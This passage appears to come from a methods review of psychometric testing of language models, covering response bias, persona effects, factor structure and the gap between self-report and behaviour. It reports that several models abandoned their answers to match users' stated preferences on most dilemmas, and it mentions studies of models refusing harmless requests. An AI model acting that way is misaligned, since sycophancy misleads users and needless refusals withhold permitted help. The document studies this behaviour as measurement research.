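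The size of the difference is very uncertain. DeepSeek's odds of giving these items a higher rating were an estimated one eighth or so of what they would otherwise have been, but the 95% interval runs from less than a hundredth to nine tenths. DeepSeek wrote that, as an AI, it has no personal goals and no wish to impress anyone. Gemini also denied wanting to impress people, but it compared its developers' evaluations to a kind of success and chose "a little like me". These explanations suggest that the two models may differ in how they apply a question about ambition to a computer program, rather than in how they rank ambition among human values.

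Telling a model to answer as someone of a given nationality doesn't reliably make it represent that culture. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan and colleagues (2025) found that models' cultural leanings shifted with the format of the question, that agreement with a culture on some issues was a poor guide to agreement on others, and that prompts to adopt a culture had erratic effects. A tester who reports that a model "answers like a Japanese respondent" therefore needs to show that the result holds when the format changes and on questions left out of the original comparison.

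### Forced choices and open answers

A questionnaire score requires a rating for every item, so researchers often make it difficult or impossible for a model to decline. Kovač and colleagues took the most probable of the permitted letters as the answer, even if the model would otherwise have written something else. Lee and colleagues told the models always to choose a letter. They considered whether this instruction had caused the inertia and argued that it hadn't, because the ranking of values was nearly the same with and without personas. But that comparison changes the persona but not the answer format, so it can't rule out an effect of the format.

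In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger and colleagues (2024) tested how the answer format affects the political opinions that models express. They used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 political statements and four levels of agreement, with no neutral option. Models often gave no clear choice unless the prompt forced them to, and different ways of forcing a choice produced different answers. Small changes in wording also changed some answers. The opinions changed again when the models could write freely about the same statements. A model's position on the political compass may therefore depend partly on the instruction that forced the answer.

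Suppose a model responds to a statement about taxes 100 times. When it can answer freely, it presents both sides in 70 runs, agrees in 10 and disagrees in 20. When the prompt requires a choice, it agrees in 60 and disagrees in 40. The forced answers suggest that the model leans towards agreement, but a user who asks for its opinion will usually get both sides, and will otherwise get disagreement twice as often as agreement.

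Open answers are closer to what most users see, but a tester has to classify them, for example by having a second model sort them into agreement, disagreement, balanced answers and refusals, then checking a sample by hand. Even extracting a single answer letter from a longer reply causes some errors. Lee and colleagues compared five models on this task and found accuracies from 93% to 100%. If the classifier counts balanced answers as agreement, a persona that only makes a model's answers wordier could seem to change its politics.

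The models in these studies came out between 2023 and early 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to how far a persona will shift a newer model's answers. Anyone testing a newer model should give it the same statements in both formats, with and without the persona in each. A shift that appears only with forced choices reflects the questionnaire and may not appear in conversation.

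## Checking whether questionnaire scores measure a trait

A model that rates every questionnaire item 4 is perfectly consistent, but its extraversion score will be high if all the items describe an outgoing person and low if they all describe a shy one. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) found that five of 56 models gave every item on a 300-item personality inventory the same rating. Most models' ratings depend on the item, but a weaker form of this tendency can still produce a consistent score that has little to do with a trait.

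This tendency is a response bias: the model favours one end of the scale, or one labelled option, whatever the item says.

### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer and colleagues describe the rating that model i gives to item j as

x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

Here m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5), and θ_i is the model's level of the trait. The keying k_j is +1 for a forward-keyed item, where agreement indicates more of the trait, and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias b_i is positive if the model tends to pick high numbers and negative if it tends to pick low ones. The last term is noise.

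The trait pushes the ratings of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions, while the bias pushes them in the same direction. Over many items the noise averages out, so the mean raw ratings are

forward mean F = θ + b

reverse mean R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting one from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model's mean rating is 4.2 on the forward-keyed extraversion items and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed ones. Both means are above the midpoint of 3, so on average the model rated itself as both talkative and quiet. Its trait level is 3 + (4.2 − 3.4)/2 = 3.4, and its bias toward agreement is (4.2 + 3.4)/2 − 3 = 0.8.

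A tester who used only the forward-keyed items would report a score of 4.2 and call the model extraverted. One who used only the reverse-keyed items would subtract 3.4 from 6, report 2.6 and call it slightly introverted. With equal numbers of both, the bias cancels and the score is 3.4. In general, if a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the score is θ + b(1 − 2p), so a scale with 30% reverse-keyed items would give this model 3.72.

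The same check works for tasks such as choosing between two lotteries. A tester can label the risky lottery B in some problems and A in others. A model that consistently picks the risky lottery will switch letters, while one that is biased towards the letter B will keep answering B.

The estimate of b for a single model assumes that the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items are equally easy to agree with. If the forward-keyed items are mild and the reverse-keyed ones are extreme, such as "I never speak to strangers", even an unbiased respondent may disagree with more of one kind than the other. Computing b for people who answered the same items shows how much the items contribute to it.

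### How much of the difference between models is bias

The formulas for F and R also give a test for a whole group of models. If the models differ mainly in the trait, those with a high F will have a low R. If they differ mainly in bias, F and R will rise together. When trait and bias are independent, with variances σ_θ² and σ_b², and the noise is negligible,

Cov(F, R) = σ_b² − σ_θ²

Var(F) = Var(R) = σ_b² + σ_θ²

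The correlation between F and R is the first quantity divided by the second:

ρ = (σ_b² − σ_θ²)/(σ_b² + σ_θ²)

Adding 1 to both sides gives 2σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_θ²) on the right, and halving that gives the share of the variation that comes from bias:

bias share = (1 + ρ)/2

A correlation of −1 means no bias variance, and +1 means no trait variance. A correlation of zero can mean equal amounts of trait and bias variance, but ratings that are pure noise would also give zero, so the test needs many items of each kind.

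Meyer and colleagues applied it to the IPIP-NEO, which has at least 24 forward-keyed and 24 reverse-keyed items for each of the Big Five. They tested 56 instruction-tuned models, of which 46 were open, with 1 to 70 billion weights, and ten were proprietary, from the Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini, Qwen and Grok families. Each model rated every item in a fresh context, without a persona. They compared the models with 20,993 people who had filled in the same inventory.

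| Trait | Correlation of F and R, models | Correlation of F and R, people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

Bias therefore accounts for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, depending on the trait, and for 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Without the five models that gave the same number throughout, the range for models is still about 78% to 87%. The correlations hardly changed when the researchers kept only reverse-keyed items without a negation, so the result doesn't come from models misreading the word "not" in those items.

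Larger open models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones, and the relation with size was not significant for any trait. Averaged over the personality and risk scales that have both kinds of item, the proprietary models' absolute bias was 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the open models and 0.09 for the average person. But 0.09 is a demanding standard for a single model, because in an average over thousands of people, tendencies to agree and to disagree cancel out. On the personality inventory, the proprietary models were about as biased as the median individual on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as biased on openness and extraversion.

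### How bias can make a scale look reliable

Cronbach's alpha is high whenever the items rise and fall together, which bias can cause as easily as a trait can. Let σ_θ² be the variance of the trait and σ_b² the variance of the bias. After the tester reverses the reverse-keyed ratings, the covariance of two items is σ_θ² + σ_b² if they have the same keying and σ_θ² − σ_b² if they have opposite keying.

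The table shows what this does to an invented ten-item scale. Each item has a total variance of 1, of which 0.4 is noise. In one group of respondents, the trait contributes 0.5 and bias 0.1. In the other group, the trait contributes 0.1 and bias 0.5.

| Reverse-keyed items | Alpha, respondents differ mostly in the trait | Alpha, respondents differ mostly in bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
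| 3 of 10 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.91 | 0.32 |

With no reverse-keyed items, alpha can't distinguish the two groups at all.

Language models' answers to real scales follow this pattern closely. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 instruments: the five IPIP-NEO scales and 24 questionnaires and tasks that measure risk-taking. Among models, the correlation between an instrument's share of reverse-keyed items and the average agreement between its items was −0.95. Among people, it was −0.41. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alphas were between 0.85 and 0.96, which most psychologists would call good or excellent. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items fell to about zero, and alpha was as low as −0.52 on one task. The researchers tried ten ways of presenting the items, and the correlation among models between reverse-keying and agreement stayed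 between −0.83 and −0.95.

If a questionnaire has only forward-keyed items, a high alpha is not evidence that the models compared on it differ in the trait.

### Objections to the bias estimate

Bias can make up a large share of the variance in scores without being large itself, if trait levels vary little. Suppose people's trait levels have a standard deviation of 0.6 and their biases have a standard deviation of 0.25. Bias then makes up 15% of the variance. If models have the same spread of bias, but their trait levels have a standard deviation of only 0.1, the share is 86%. Models may have similar trait levels because developers train assistants towards similar manners.

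Some evidence supports the idea that models share a character. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a Big Five inventory to 244 models from 49 families and found that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Instruction-tuned versions scored higher than their base models on socially desirable traits, which also fits this idea. However, a shared character doesn't explain the size of the biases that Meyer and colleagues measured, which for most models were well above the human level. Their models' trait estimates also clustered around the midpoint on all five traits, but models that shared an agreeable character should score clearly above it on agreeableness. A model whose ratings don't depend on the items ends up at the midpoint automatically.

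Even if the objection is right, it doesn't make the comparisons between assistants valid. A questionnaire might correctly show that assistants in general are polite and still be useless for telling which of two assistants is more polite.

Some of what the formula counts as bias may also come from the content of the items. A model that denies having any feelings could give a 1 both to "I often feel anxious" and to "I often feel calm". The formula would assign it a trait level of 3 and a bias of −2, although its answers follow from a consistent position on what a computer program can feel. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single component explained 47.1% of the variance between models in the questionnaire scores. Models at one end endorsed statements about inner experience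 more readily, and models at the other end favoured socially desirable statements.

This can't account for all the bias, since lottery choices involve no claims about feelings, and the average bias was larger on the risk instruments (0.51) than on the personality instruments (0.30). Plisiecki and colleagues also call their interpretation partial. Ratings of the items' meaning, including inner experience and social desirability, explained 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were tied to the component.

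The bias share for proprietary models is very uncertain because the group contains only ten models. If F and R correlated at 0.3 among ten models, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.41 to 0.78, which corresponds to a bias share between 30% and 89%. The main figures therefore mostly describe open models, half of which had 7.5 billion weights or fewer.

Meyer and colleagues also tested only default behaviour, because they considered it the most important for how people use a model. That is reasonable, but few users ask for a single number in an otherwise empty conversation. The researchers recorded only the most probable answer, which can differ from the average of many sampled answers.

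Even after the bias is removed, a score may reflect social desirability or memorisation rather than a trait. A model that gives socially desirable answers will agree with "I stay calm" and disagree with "I panic easily", so the correction doesn't remove this effect. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models and found strong signs that popular questionnaires, including the BFI and the 40-item PVQ, had been part of their training data. A model that has learned which items count towards agreeableness can answer coherently whichever way the items are worded. To check for memorisation, a tester can write new items in both directions and see whether they give the same trait level as the published ones.

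### Differences between personas and differences between models

Serapio-García and colleagues found that large instruction-tuned models gave reliable and well-separated trait scores. Their finding and these results can both hold, because they compared one model's scores across different biographies, while Meyer and colleagues compared different models without biographies. The invented figures below show how the same model can pass one test and fail the other.

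| Model and character | Trait level | Bias | Forward mean | Reverse mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, told to be shy | 2.0 | +0.6 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| A, told to be outgoing | 4.0 | +0.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| A, no persona | 3.2 | +0.6 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| B, no persona | 3.2 | −0.2 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Between model A's two characters, the forward mean rises by two points and the reverse mean falls by two, as it should when only the trait changes. From A's default version to B's, both means fall by 0.8 because the models differ only in bias. Model A's bias is the same for all its characters, so it adds no variation between them and can't inflate an alpha computed across them.

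Each kind of evidence supports a different use. A researcher who wants one model to simulate many respondents needs evidence that the scores distinguish personas. A company that wants to say its assistant is more agreeable than a competitor's needs evidence that the scores distinguish models, and a high alpha across biographies doesn't provide it. If the questionnaire is unbalanced, bias can still mislead the researcher by shifting all the simulated respondents' scores up or down together.

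Running the same prompt repeatedly is a third source of variation. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, treated about 400 runs each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as if each run were a different person. They had to assume that a model resembles a population because, as they point out, researchers can't validate a questionnaire on one individual.

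### Testing the factor structure

A Big Five questionnaire is supposed to measure five separate traits. Factor analysis tests this using the correlations between item ratings. A factor is an unobserved quantity that influences several items, and an item's loading is the strength and direction of that influence. The table shows invented loadings for four items, using the raw ratings.

| Item | Extraversion factor | Neuroticism factor | Bias factor, if there is only bias |
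|---|---|---|---|
| "I am talkative" | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 |
| "I am quiet" | −0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| "I worry a lot" | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| "I stay calm" | 0 | −0.7 | 0.7 |

The two middle columns show the pattern that a questionnaire's designers aim for, in which each item loads on one factor and reverse-keyed items load with the opposite sign. If the factors are unrelated and the ratings are standardised, the expected correlation between two items is the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor. For "talkative" and "quiet" it is 0.8 × −0.7 = −0.56. If the answers reflected only bias, it would be 0.7 × 0.7 = +0.49.

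An exploratory factor analysis estimates all the loadings from the data. A confirmatory factor analysis fixes some loadings at zero in advance, based on the theory, and measures how well the rest reproduce the observed correlations. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit. Researchers usually look for at least 0.95.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues ran both analyses on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023). Each model answered the BFI-2, a 60-item successor to the BFI, as 100 characters with short biographies, such as a vegan who practises yoga and works in marketing. In people's answers, the items load on five factors, one for each trait, but no model's answers showed this pattern. GPT-4 was the only model whose answers separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items, and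 it did so only partly.

GPT-4's average alpha was at least 0.90, but a model with one factor per trait fitted its answers poorly. The average CFI was 0.74 when GPT-4 answered each item in a fresh context and 0.78 when it could see its earlier answers. Alpha assumes that the items reflect one common factor, so Sühr and colleagues argue that it can't be read as reliability when that assumption fails. The one-factor model doesn't clearly distinguish GPT-4 from people, because its CFI for people was only 0.79. A model that divides each trait into three narrower parts, as the designers of the BFI-2 intended, gives better evidence of a difference. Its CFI was 0.90 for people and between 0.50 and 0.55 for GPT-4.

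Adding a constant to all of a model's ratings leaves the correlations between items unchanged, so a fixed bias can't explain this failure. Either the bias varied between characters, or the biographies contained too little about personality to make the answers vary in five separate ways. Serapio-García and colleagues got good results with the same kind of biography, but they correlated total scores and didn't test whether individual items followed the five-factor pattern. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the longer inventory in that study may have helped, or that its PaLM models were better at simulating people.

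Peereboom and colleagues gave GPT models a six-trait inventory repeatedly. For GPT-3.5, confirmatory factor analysis gave an impossible result, with correlations between factors above 1, and for GPT-4 it found no solution. A newer version of GPT-4 gave the same answer to some items in every run, so they couldn't analyse its answers. These failures are weak evidence that the models lack traits, since one person with firm traits would also give nearly the same answers every time.

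Comparisons between models avoid that problem. Zierahn and colleagues found that four of the Big Five traits merged into one across their 244 models, with correlations of at least 0.92. Five scores from such a group give hardly more information than two would. One explanation is that training has pushed some models more strongly than others to describe themselves as generally admirable, which would move several traits at once.

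### Measurement invariance

Saying that a model is "more agreeable than the average person" requires more than a similar factor structure. The questionnaire must also work in the same way for models and people, a property called measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives the formal definition:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X stands for the answers, ξ for the trait level, g for the group and F for the probability distribution. The equation means that once the trait level is known, knowing whether the respondent is a person or a model doesn't help predict the answers.

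Researchers test this in steps. They model a rating as an intercept, plus a loading times the trait level, plus noise. Metric invariance requires equal loadings in both groups, scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, and the strictest version also requires equal noise.

Suppose the item "I am talkative" has a loading of 1 for both people and a model, but an intercept of 0 for people and 0.8 for the model. A person and a model that both have an extraversion level of 3 will give ratings of 3 and 3.8. Metric invariance holds, since a one-point rise in extraversion raises both ratings by one point. Scalar invariance fails, so the 0.8 difference doesn't show that the model is more extraverted.

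A constant response bias has this effect because it adds b to the intercept of every item. A tester could then compare two personas of the same model, but could not compare the model's score with a human average.

Before comparing the groups, researchers need a factor model that fits each group separately. Sühr and colleagues found no factor model that fit any of their language models, so they could not take the later steps. Peereboom and colleagues had to stop at the same point. The 2025 position paper argues that when invariance fails, either the test is flawed or personality works differently in language models, if they have a personality at all.

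The same requirement applies to comparisons between two models or two languages. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave nine models seven instruments in both Chinese and English. It looked only for reproducible response profiles, a more modest aim than measuring human-like traits. A stable bias can also produce a reproducible profile, so it can identify a model without describing its character.

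### Whether there is a trait to measure

A failed test does not show whether the questionnaire is wrong for language models or the models have no stable dispositions. Zierahn, Cachero and two co-authors addressed the second possibility earlier in 2026 in *LLMs Aren't Human*, a position paper on the Big Five. They list six properties that psychologists expect of a personality trait: it should be internal, be stable over time, be consistent across situations, distinguish individuals, influence behaviour and summarise it usefully. After reviewing the literature, they conclude that language models do not fully meet any of the six.

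Their case is strongest on the last property, since items such as "I leave my belongings around" make little sense for a program. The studies they cite on stability over time and influence on behaviour are few or contradictory, so both questions remain open. They also count a model's readiness to adopt an assigned personality as evidence against consistency across situations. This is less convincing, because a person playing a shy character will also give different answers without having changed personality.

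There is evidence that models differ in ways bias can't produce. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words five times each on properties such as how exciting or how moral they are. A general bias raises or lowers all of a model's ratings together, so the researchers looked for differences tied to particular words, such as one model rating "storm" as unusually exciting but "parade" as unusually calm. These differences made up 16.9% of the variance on average, from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for association with gender. A model's deviations on one property were also best predicted by its own deviations on the others, so they seem to form a pattern specific to that model.

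Word ratings aren't personality traits, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the pattern predicts anything a model does. Another possibility is to adapt or write questionnaires specifically for language models. Zierahn and colleagues found that the original Big Five items failed to meet experts' standards for relevant content, but that adapted items could meet them. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 new items about habits such as adding disclaimers and refusing harmless requests, with about half of the direct statements reverse-keyed. The answers of 25 models formed five factors that reappeared when he split the data, with alphas of at least 0.93, but the scores barely matched people's ratings of the same models' behaviour.

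## Checking whether a persona changes behaviour as well as answers

An instruction can change how a model describes itself without changing what it does. To check, a tester gives the model a persona with a particular trait, then collects the model's self-report and measures a behaviour that the trait should affect. The tester then repeats both measurements without the persona.

Suppose a model scores 3.8 for agreeableness and abandons its own opinion in 40% of disagreements with users. An instruction to adopt an agreeable persona raises the score to 4.8. The instruction has changed the model's behaviour as well as its self-description if the model now abandons its opinion in 60% of disagreements, but has changed little except the self-description if that share rises only to 41%.

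### Four tasks that measure behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, adapted four tasks that psychologists use with people.

The Columbia Card Task measures risk-taking. The prompt describes 32 face-down cards. Each good card adds points, while a bad card takes points away and ends the game. The model answers with the number of cards it would turn over, and a higher number means more risk.

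The prompt also includes an instruction to maximise points, so one answer is best whatever the player's personality. Suppose 31 cards each gain the player 30 points and one loses 250. After the player turns k good cards, 31 − k good cards and the bad one remain, so turning another raises the expected score if 30 × (31 − k) is more than 250. This is true up to k = 22, so the best choice is 23 cards. A model that does this calculation can answer 23 in any persona.

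The conformity task measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The model answers a moral dilemma with yes or no. It then sees the same dilemma with a comment from a user who prefers the opposite answer, and the score is the share of dilemmas on which it switches. Some switches can be random. If a model says yes to a dilemma 70% of the time, two independent answers will differ in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases even without the user's comment. A tester can measure this random switching by asking each question twice without the comment.

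The confidence task is meant to measure honesty, but it detects overconfidence and inconsistency, which are not the same as lying. The model answers a factual question in one word and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. It later sees its answer again and gives a second rating. A model that averages 9 out of 10 but gets 60% of the answers right is overconfident by 30 percentage points. A gap between the two ratings shows inconsistency.

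The association task measures bias by asking the model to assign words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups, for example Black or White. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that neither group gets more of the pleasant words.

### An agreeable persona and a self-controlled one

Han and colleagues first gave 12 instruction-tuned models the questionnaires and tasks without a special persona. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Qwen3 235B was the only model whose links matched the human directions clearly more often than chance, at 82%.

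They then tested two personas, each phrased three ways. One phrasing of the first was "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." The second persona had strong self-regulation, or impulse control. They expected the agreeable character to switch answers more often and the self-controlled one to turn over fewer cards.

A logistic regression measured each effect by predicting from a score whether the persona had been in the prompt. The coefficient β is the change in the log odds that the persona was present when the score rises by one standard deviation. For one phrasing of the agreeable persona, β was 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness, so a rise of one standard deviation multiplied the odds by e^3.95, or about 52. For sycophancy, β was 0.03 (p = 0.67), which multiplies the odds by 1.03.

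| Persona | Measure | β across the three phrasings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-reported agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 |
| Agreeable | Switching to the user's answer | −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Self-controlled | Self-reported self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 |
| Self-controlled | Self-reported conscientiousness | 4.2 to 4.8 |
| Self-controlled | Cards turned over | −0.14 to 0.20 |

The self-controlled persona had a larger coefficient for conscientiousness than for self-regulation itself. It was also associated with lower agreeableness and openness, although nobody had requested either change.

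The gap between self-report and behaviour is too large to be an accident of one phrasing, but it would be too strong to conclude that the persona has no effect on behaviour. At least one of the three phrasings had a significant effect on sycophancy. The self-report and behavioural coefficients also aren't fully comparable, because the self-report regressions used six trait scores at once and the behavioural ones used a single score. The card result is weak evidence because the task's instructions give every character the same goal.

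### Asking about a specific intention

A broad trait predicts a single act poorly in people too. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han et al., 2026) notes that such correlations rarely exceed 0.20. At a correlation of 0.20, someone two standard deviations more agreeable than average would conform only about 0.4 standard deviations more. For small effects, β is roughly the difference between the two conditions in standard deviations, so the sycophancy effect of 0.32 is close to what the human correlation would predict, while 0.03 is far below it.

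Kocielnik and colleagues asked whether a better questionnaire would predict behaviour. Their questionnaire was based on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's intentions depend on their attitude to an act, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. Its questions are about specific acts, such as whether somebody intends to flip cards carefully in a particular card game, whereas a Big Five question might be about whether they are generally cautious. In people, stated intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

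The researchers tested 11 models on versions of the same four tasks. For each task, the questionnaire covered one of two policies, such as relying on independent judgement or deferring to others when uncertain. Each model completed about 54 runs per task, with 27 combinations of settings for each policy. Models did the task either after the questionnaire in the same conversation or in a separate one. The table shows the average within-model correlation between how strongly a model endorsed a policy and how closely its behaviour matched it.

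| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (attitude) | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Sycophancy (intention) | +0.47 | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Card game (intention) | +0.22 | +0.12 | no clear change |
| Bias (intention) | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

Big Five scores did not predict behaviour, even in the same conversation. On the first three tasks, the strongest correlation for any trait was only 0.06 to 0.07. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the four or so expected by chance, and two of the three were in the opposite direction to the one expected. Unreliable scales can't explain this, because when the models had personas, the average alphas for the five traits were between 0.79 and 0.86, about the same as in people.

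Kocielnik and colleagues interpret the negative correlations for bias as a sign that models which express stronger intentions to be fair produce more stereotyped answers, as sometimes happens when people try to suppress a bias. But the scoring can produce a negative correlation even if the bias never changes. Suppose a model always gives equally stereotyped answers. Those answers match the policy "go with intuition" well and the policy "categorise without bias" poorly. If the model endorses the fair policy more strongly, as a safety-trained assistant probably will, its answers will better match the policy it endorses less. A second analysis avoids this problem by comparing the raw bias scores of paired runs. Kocielnik and colleagues report that it also found a negative relationship, though a small subset of models accounts for the result. It is safer to conclude that a stated intention to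 be fair is no evidence of fair answers.

### How earlier answers can cause the agreement

The sycophancy results show why the tester has to give the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. If they share one, the questions and the model's ratings are still in the context when the model is given the dilemma. They can act as an instruction to be consistent, even though nobody has given one.

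When a model rates itself and then takes a behavioural test in the same conversation, the rating can cause the behaviour it appears to predict. Suppose a model has no settled tendency to stand its ground. Asked whether it intends to rely on its own judgement, it gives a 5 in half of its runs and a 2 in the other half, purely by chance. If the dilemmas follow in the same conversation, it keeps its answer on nine out of ten after a 5 and on four out of ten after a 2, so self-report and behaviour correlate strongly across runs. If the dilemmas come in a fresh conversation, it keeps its answer on six out of ten whatever rating it gave, and the correlation disappears.

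In the experiment, the models similarly almost never gave way to the user after questions about independent judgement. In separate conversations, several of the same models gave way on 75% to 100% of the dilemmas. The difference was almost total for Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. A safety test that began with questions about independence would have detected almost no sycophancy in these models.

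This doesn't show whether the wording of the questions or the model's own ratings caused the effect. A tester could test this by filling in the questionnaire for the model, giving high ratings in some conversations and low ones in others. If behaviour follows the inserted ratings, they are enough to cause the agreement. If the model stands firm in both cases, the wording of the questions is the more likely cause.

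When the researchers pooled the tasks, only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, still showed a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations. The honesty link also partly persisted. It may reflect a lasting tendency in how models report confidence, but Kocielnik and colleagues call it provisional because the two honesty policies aren't opposites and don't allow the same check on raw differences.

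The researchers then gave the models 30 different character descriptions instead of varying the settings. The characters made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task. But the link between self-report and behaviour weakened in the two models that had it, and no other model gained one. The characters differed in background, occupation and personality, so many of them may have given the model little reason to be more or less sycophantic. The result shows that a stable self-description isn't enough to produce matching behaviour, though a persona written to target one behaviour might still change it.

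### What personas do to generated text

Personas have a much clearer effect on writing. Serapio-García and colleagues found this effect in social-media posts, and *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) used a clinical scale to show it in newer models. The researchers told seven models, including GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to play a person with low, moderate or high signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each model described a typical workday and filled in a 12-item scale scored from 0 to 36. Three models then rated the description on the observer's version of the scale without seeing the persona.

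| Persona | Average self-report | Average rating of the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 2.2 |
| Low | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Moderate | 18.5 | 15.6 |
| High | 29.0 | 20.0 |

The assigned persona accounted for 92% of the variance in self-reports and about 90% in the ratings of the text. This is strong evidence that the instruction changed what the models wrote. This writing test is easier than the card game, because the model only has to describe a day that fits the character.

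In the first row, the models with no persona rated themselves almost as high as the moderate character, but their descriptions looked much more like those of the low one. The self-reports therefore ranked the three personas correctly but misplaced the default assistant. A tester who subtracts a no-persona baseline from a self-report may be subtracting a number that is a poor measure of how the default model writes.

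Five psychologists rated 20 of the descriptions without knowing which persona had produced each one. Their average ratings agreed closely with the models' average ratings, with an intraclass correlation of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the sample was small, and the 95% interval runs from 0.57 to 0.99.

A rating of this kind measures how a character comes across. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) uses two models to judge the Big Five from generated dialogue, and explicitly treats the results as perceived personality rather than as a measure of the speaker's true traits. It cites Wright and colleagues (2026), who found that language models' judgements of people's personality agreed with human judgements about as well as, or better than, the judgements of people who knew the person.

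Agreement between self-reports and behaviour in one setting doesn't guarantee it in another. In Contreras's comparison of 25 models, which used no personas, self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of the models' text, although human and model judges agreed with each other at 0.51. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but it correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words the models wrote.

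On a factor measuring how responsive and helpful an answer is, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. The correlation with the model judges' ratings remained after controlling for length and formatting. Models may use a shared standard for how a good assistant sounds, both when describing themselves and when judging others. This explanation is tentative and needs more data, because the difference between the two correlations was only just significant (p = 0.04). The possibility is still a good reason to have people rate a sample of the text whenever a model judge seems to confirm a self-report.

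### Personas that fade during a conversation

A persona may fade over the course of a conversation. In a second experiment, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had each model talk with a neutral partner that asked simple questions and offered no opinions. They collected a self-report and ratings of the text after turns 6, 12 and 18.

| Persona and measure | Turn 6 | Turn 12 | Turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
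| High, self-report | 28.2 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| High, rating of the text | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| Moderate, self-report | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| Moderate, rating of the text | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 |

The models' self-reports hardly changed while the visible signs of the character faded. For the high persona, the rating of those signs fell by 5.5 points in GPT 5.1 and by 1.6 in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The persona instruction was still in the context at turn 18, and a model can answer a questionnaire from it. A steady self-report may therefore show only that the model can still read the instruction.

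The judges rated all the text up to each point, so the fall within the conversation may have been steeper than the table suggests. If a rating works like an average over turns, the high persona's ratings of 17.5 for the first six turns and 14.0 for all 18 imply an average of 12.3 for the last 12. But judges may not average this way, and Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that they may treat longer texts differently. Agreement between the judges also fell as the text grew. The ratings may also have fallen because the conversation moved to topics that gave the character fewer chances to show, or because the bland partner gave it little to react to. A tester could check this by asking the same question, such as how the character would plan a busy morning, at the start and end of the conversation.

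Self-reports don't always stay stable during a dialogue. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models' Big Five answers moved from the assigned character towards the no-persona baseline as the dialogue went on, especially when it had a practical goal. The dialogues fitted easily within the models' context limits, so the models still had the persona instruction. Kovač and colleagues found the same movement in values scores. An ADHD persona may be more stable because its instructions resemble the scale's items, whereas a model has to infer more to answer a general personality questionnaire.

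One proposed cause of persona drift is that the instruction gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) traces this idea to Li and colleagues (2024), who found significant drift within eight rounds. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) notes that this result came from copies of Llama 2 70B talking to each other. The eight-round figure is therefore weak evidence about current models. Training that rewards agreeable, socially desirable answers may also cause a model playing a disagreeable character to return to its polite default.

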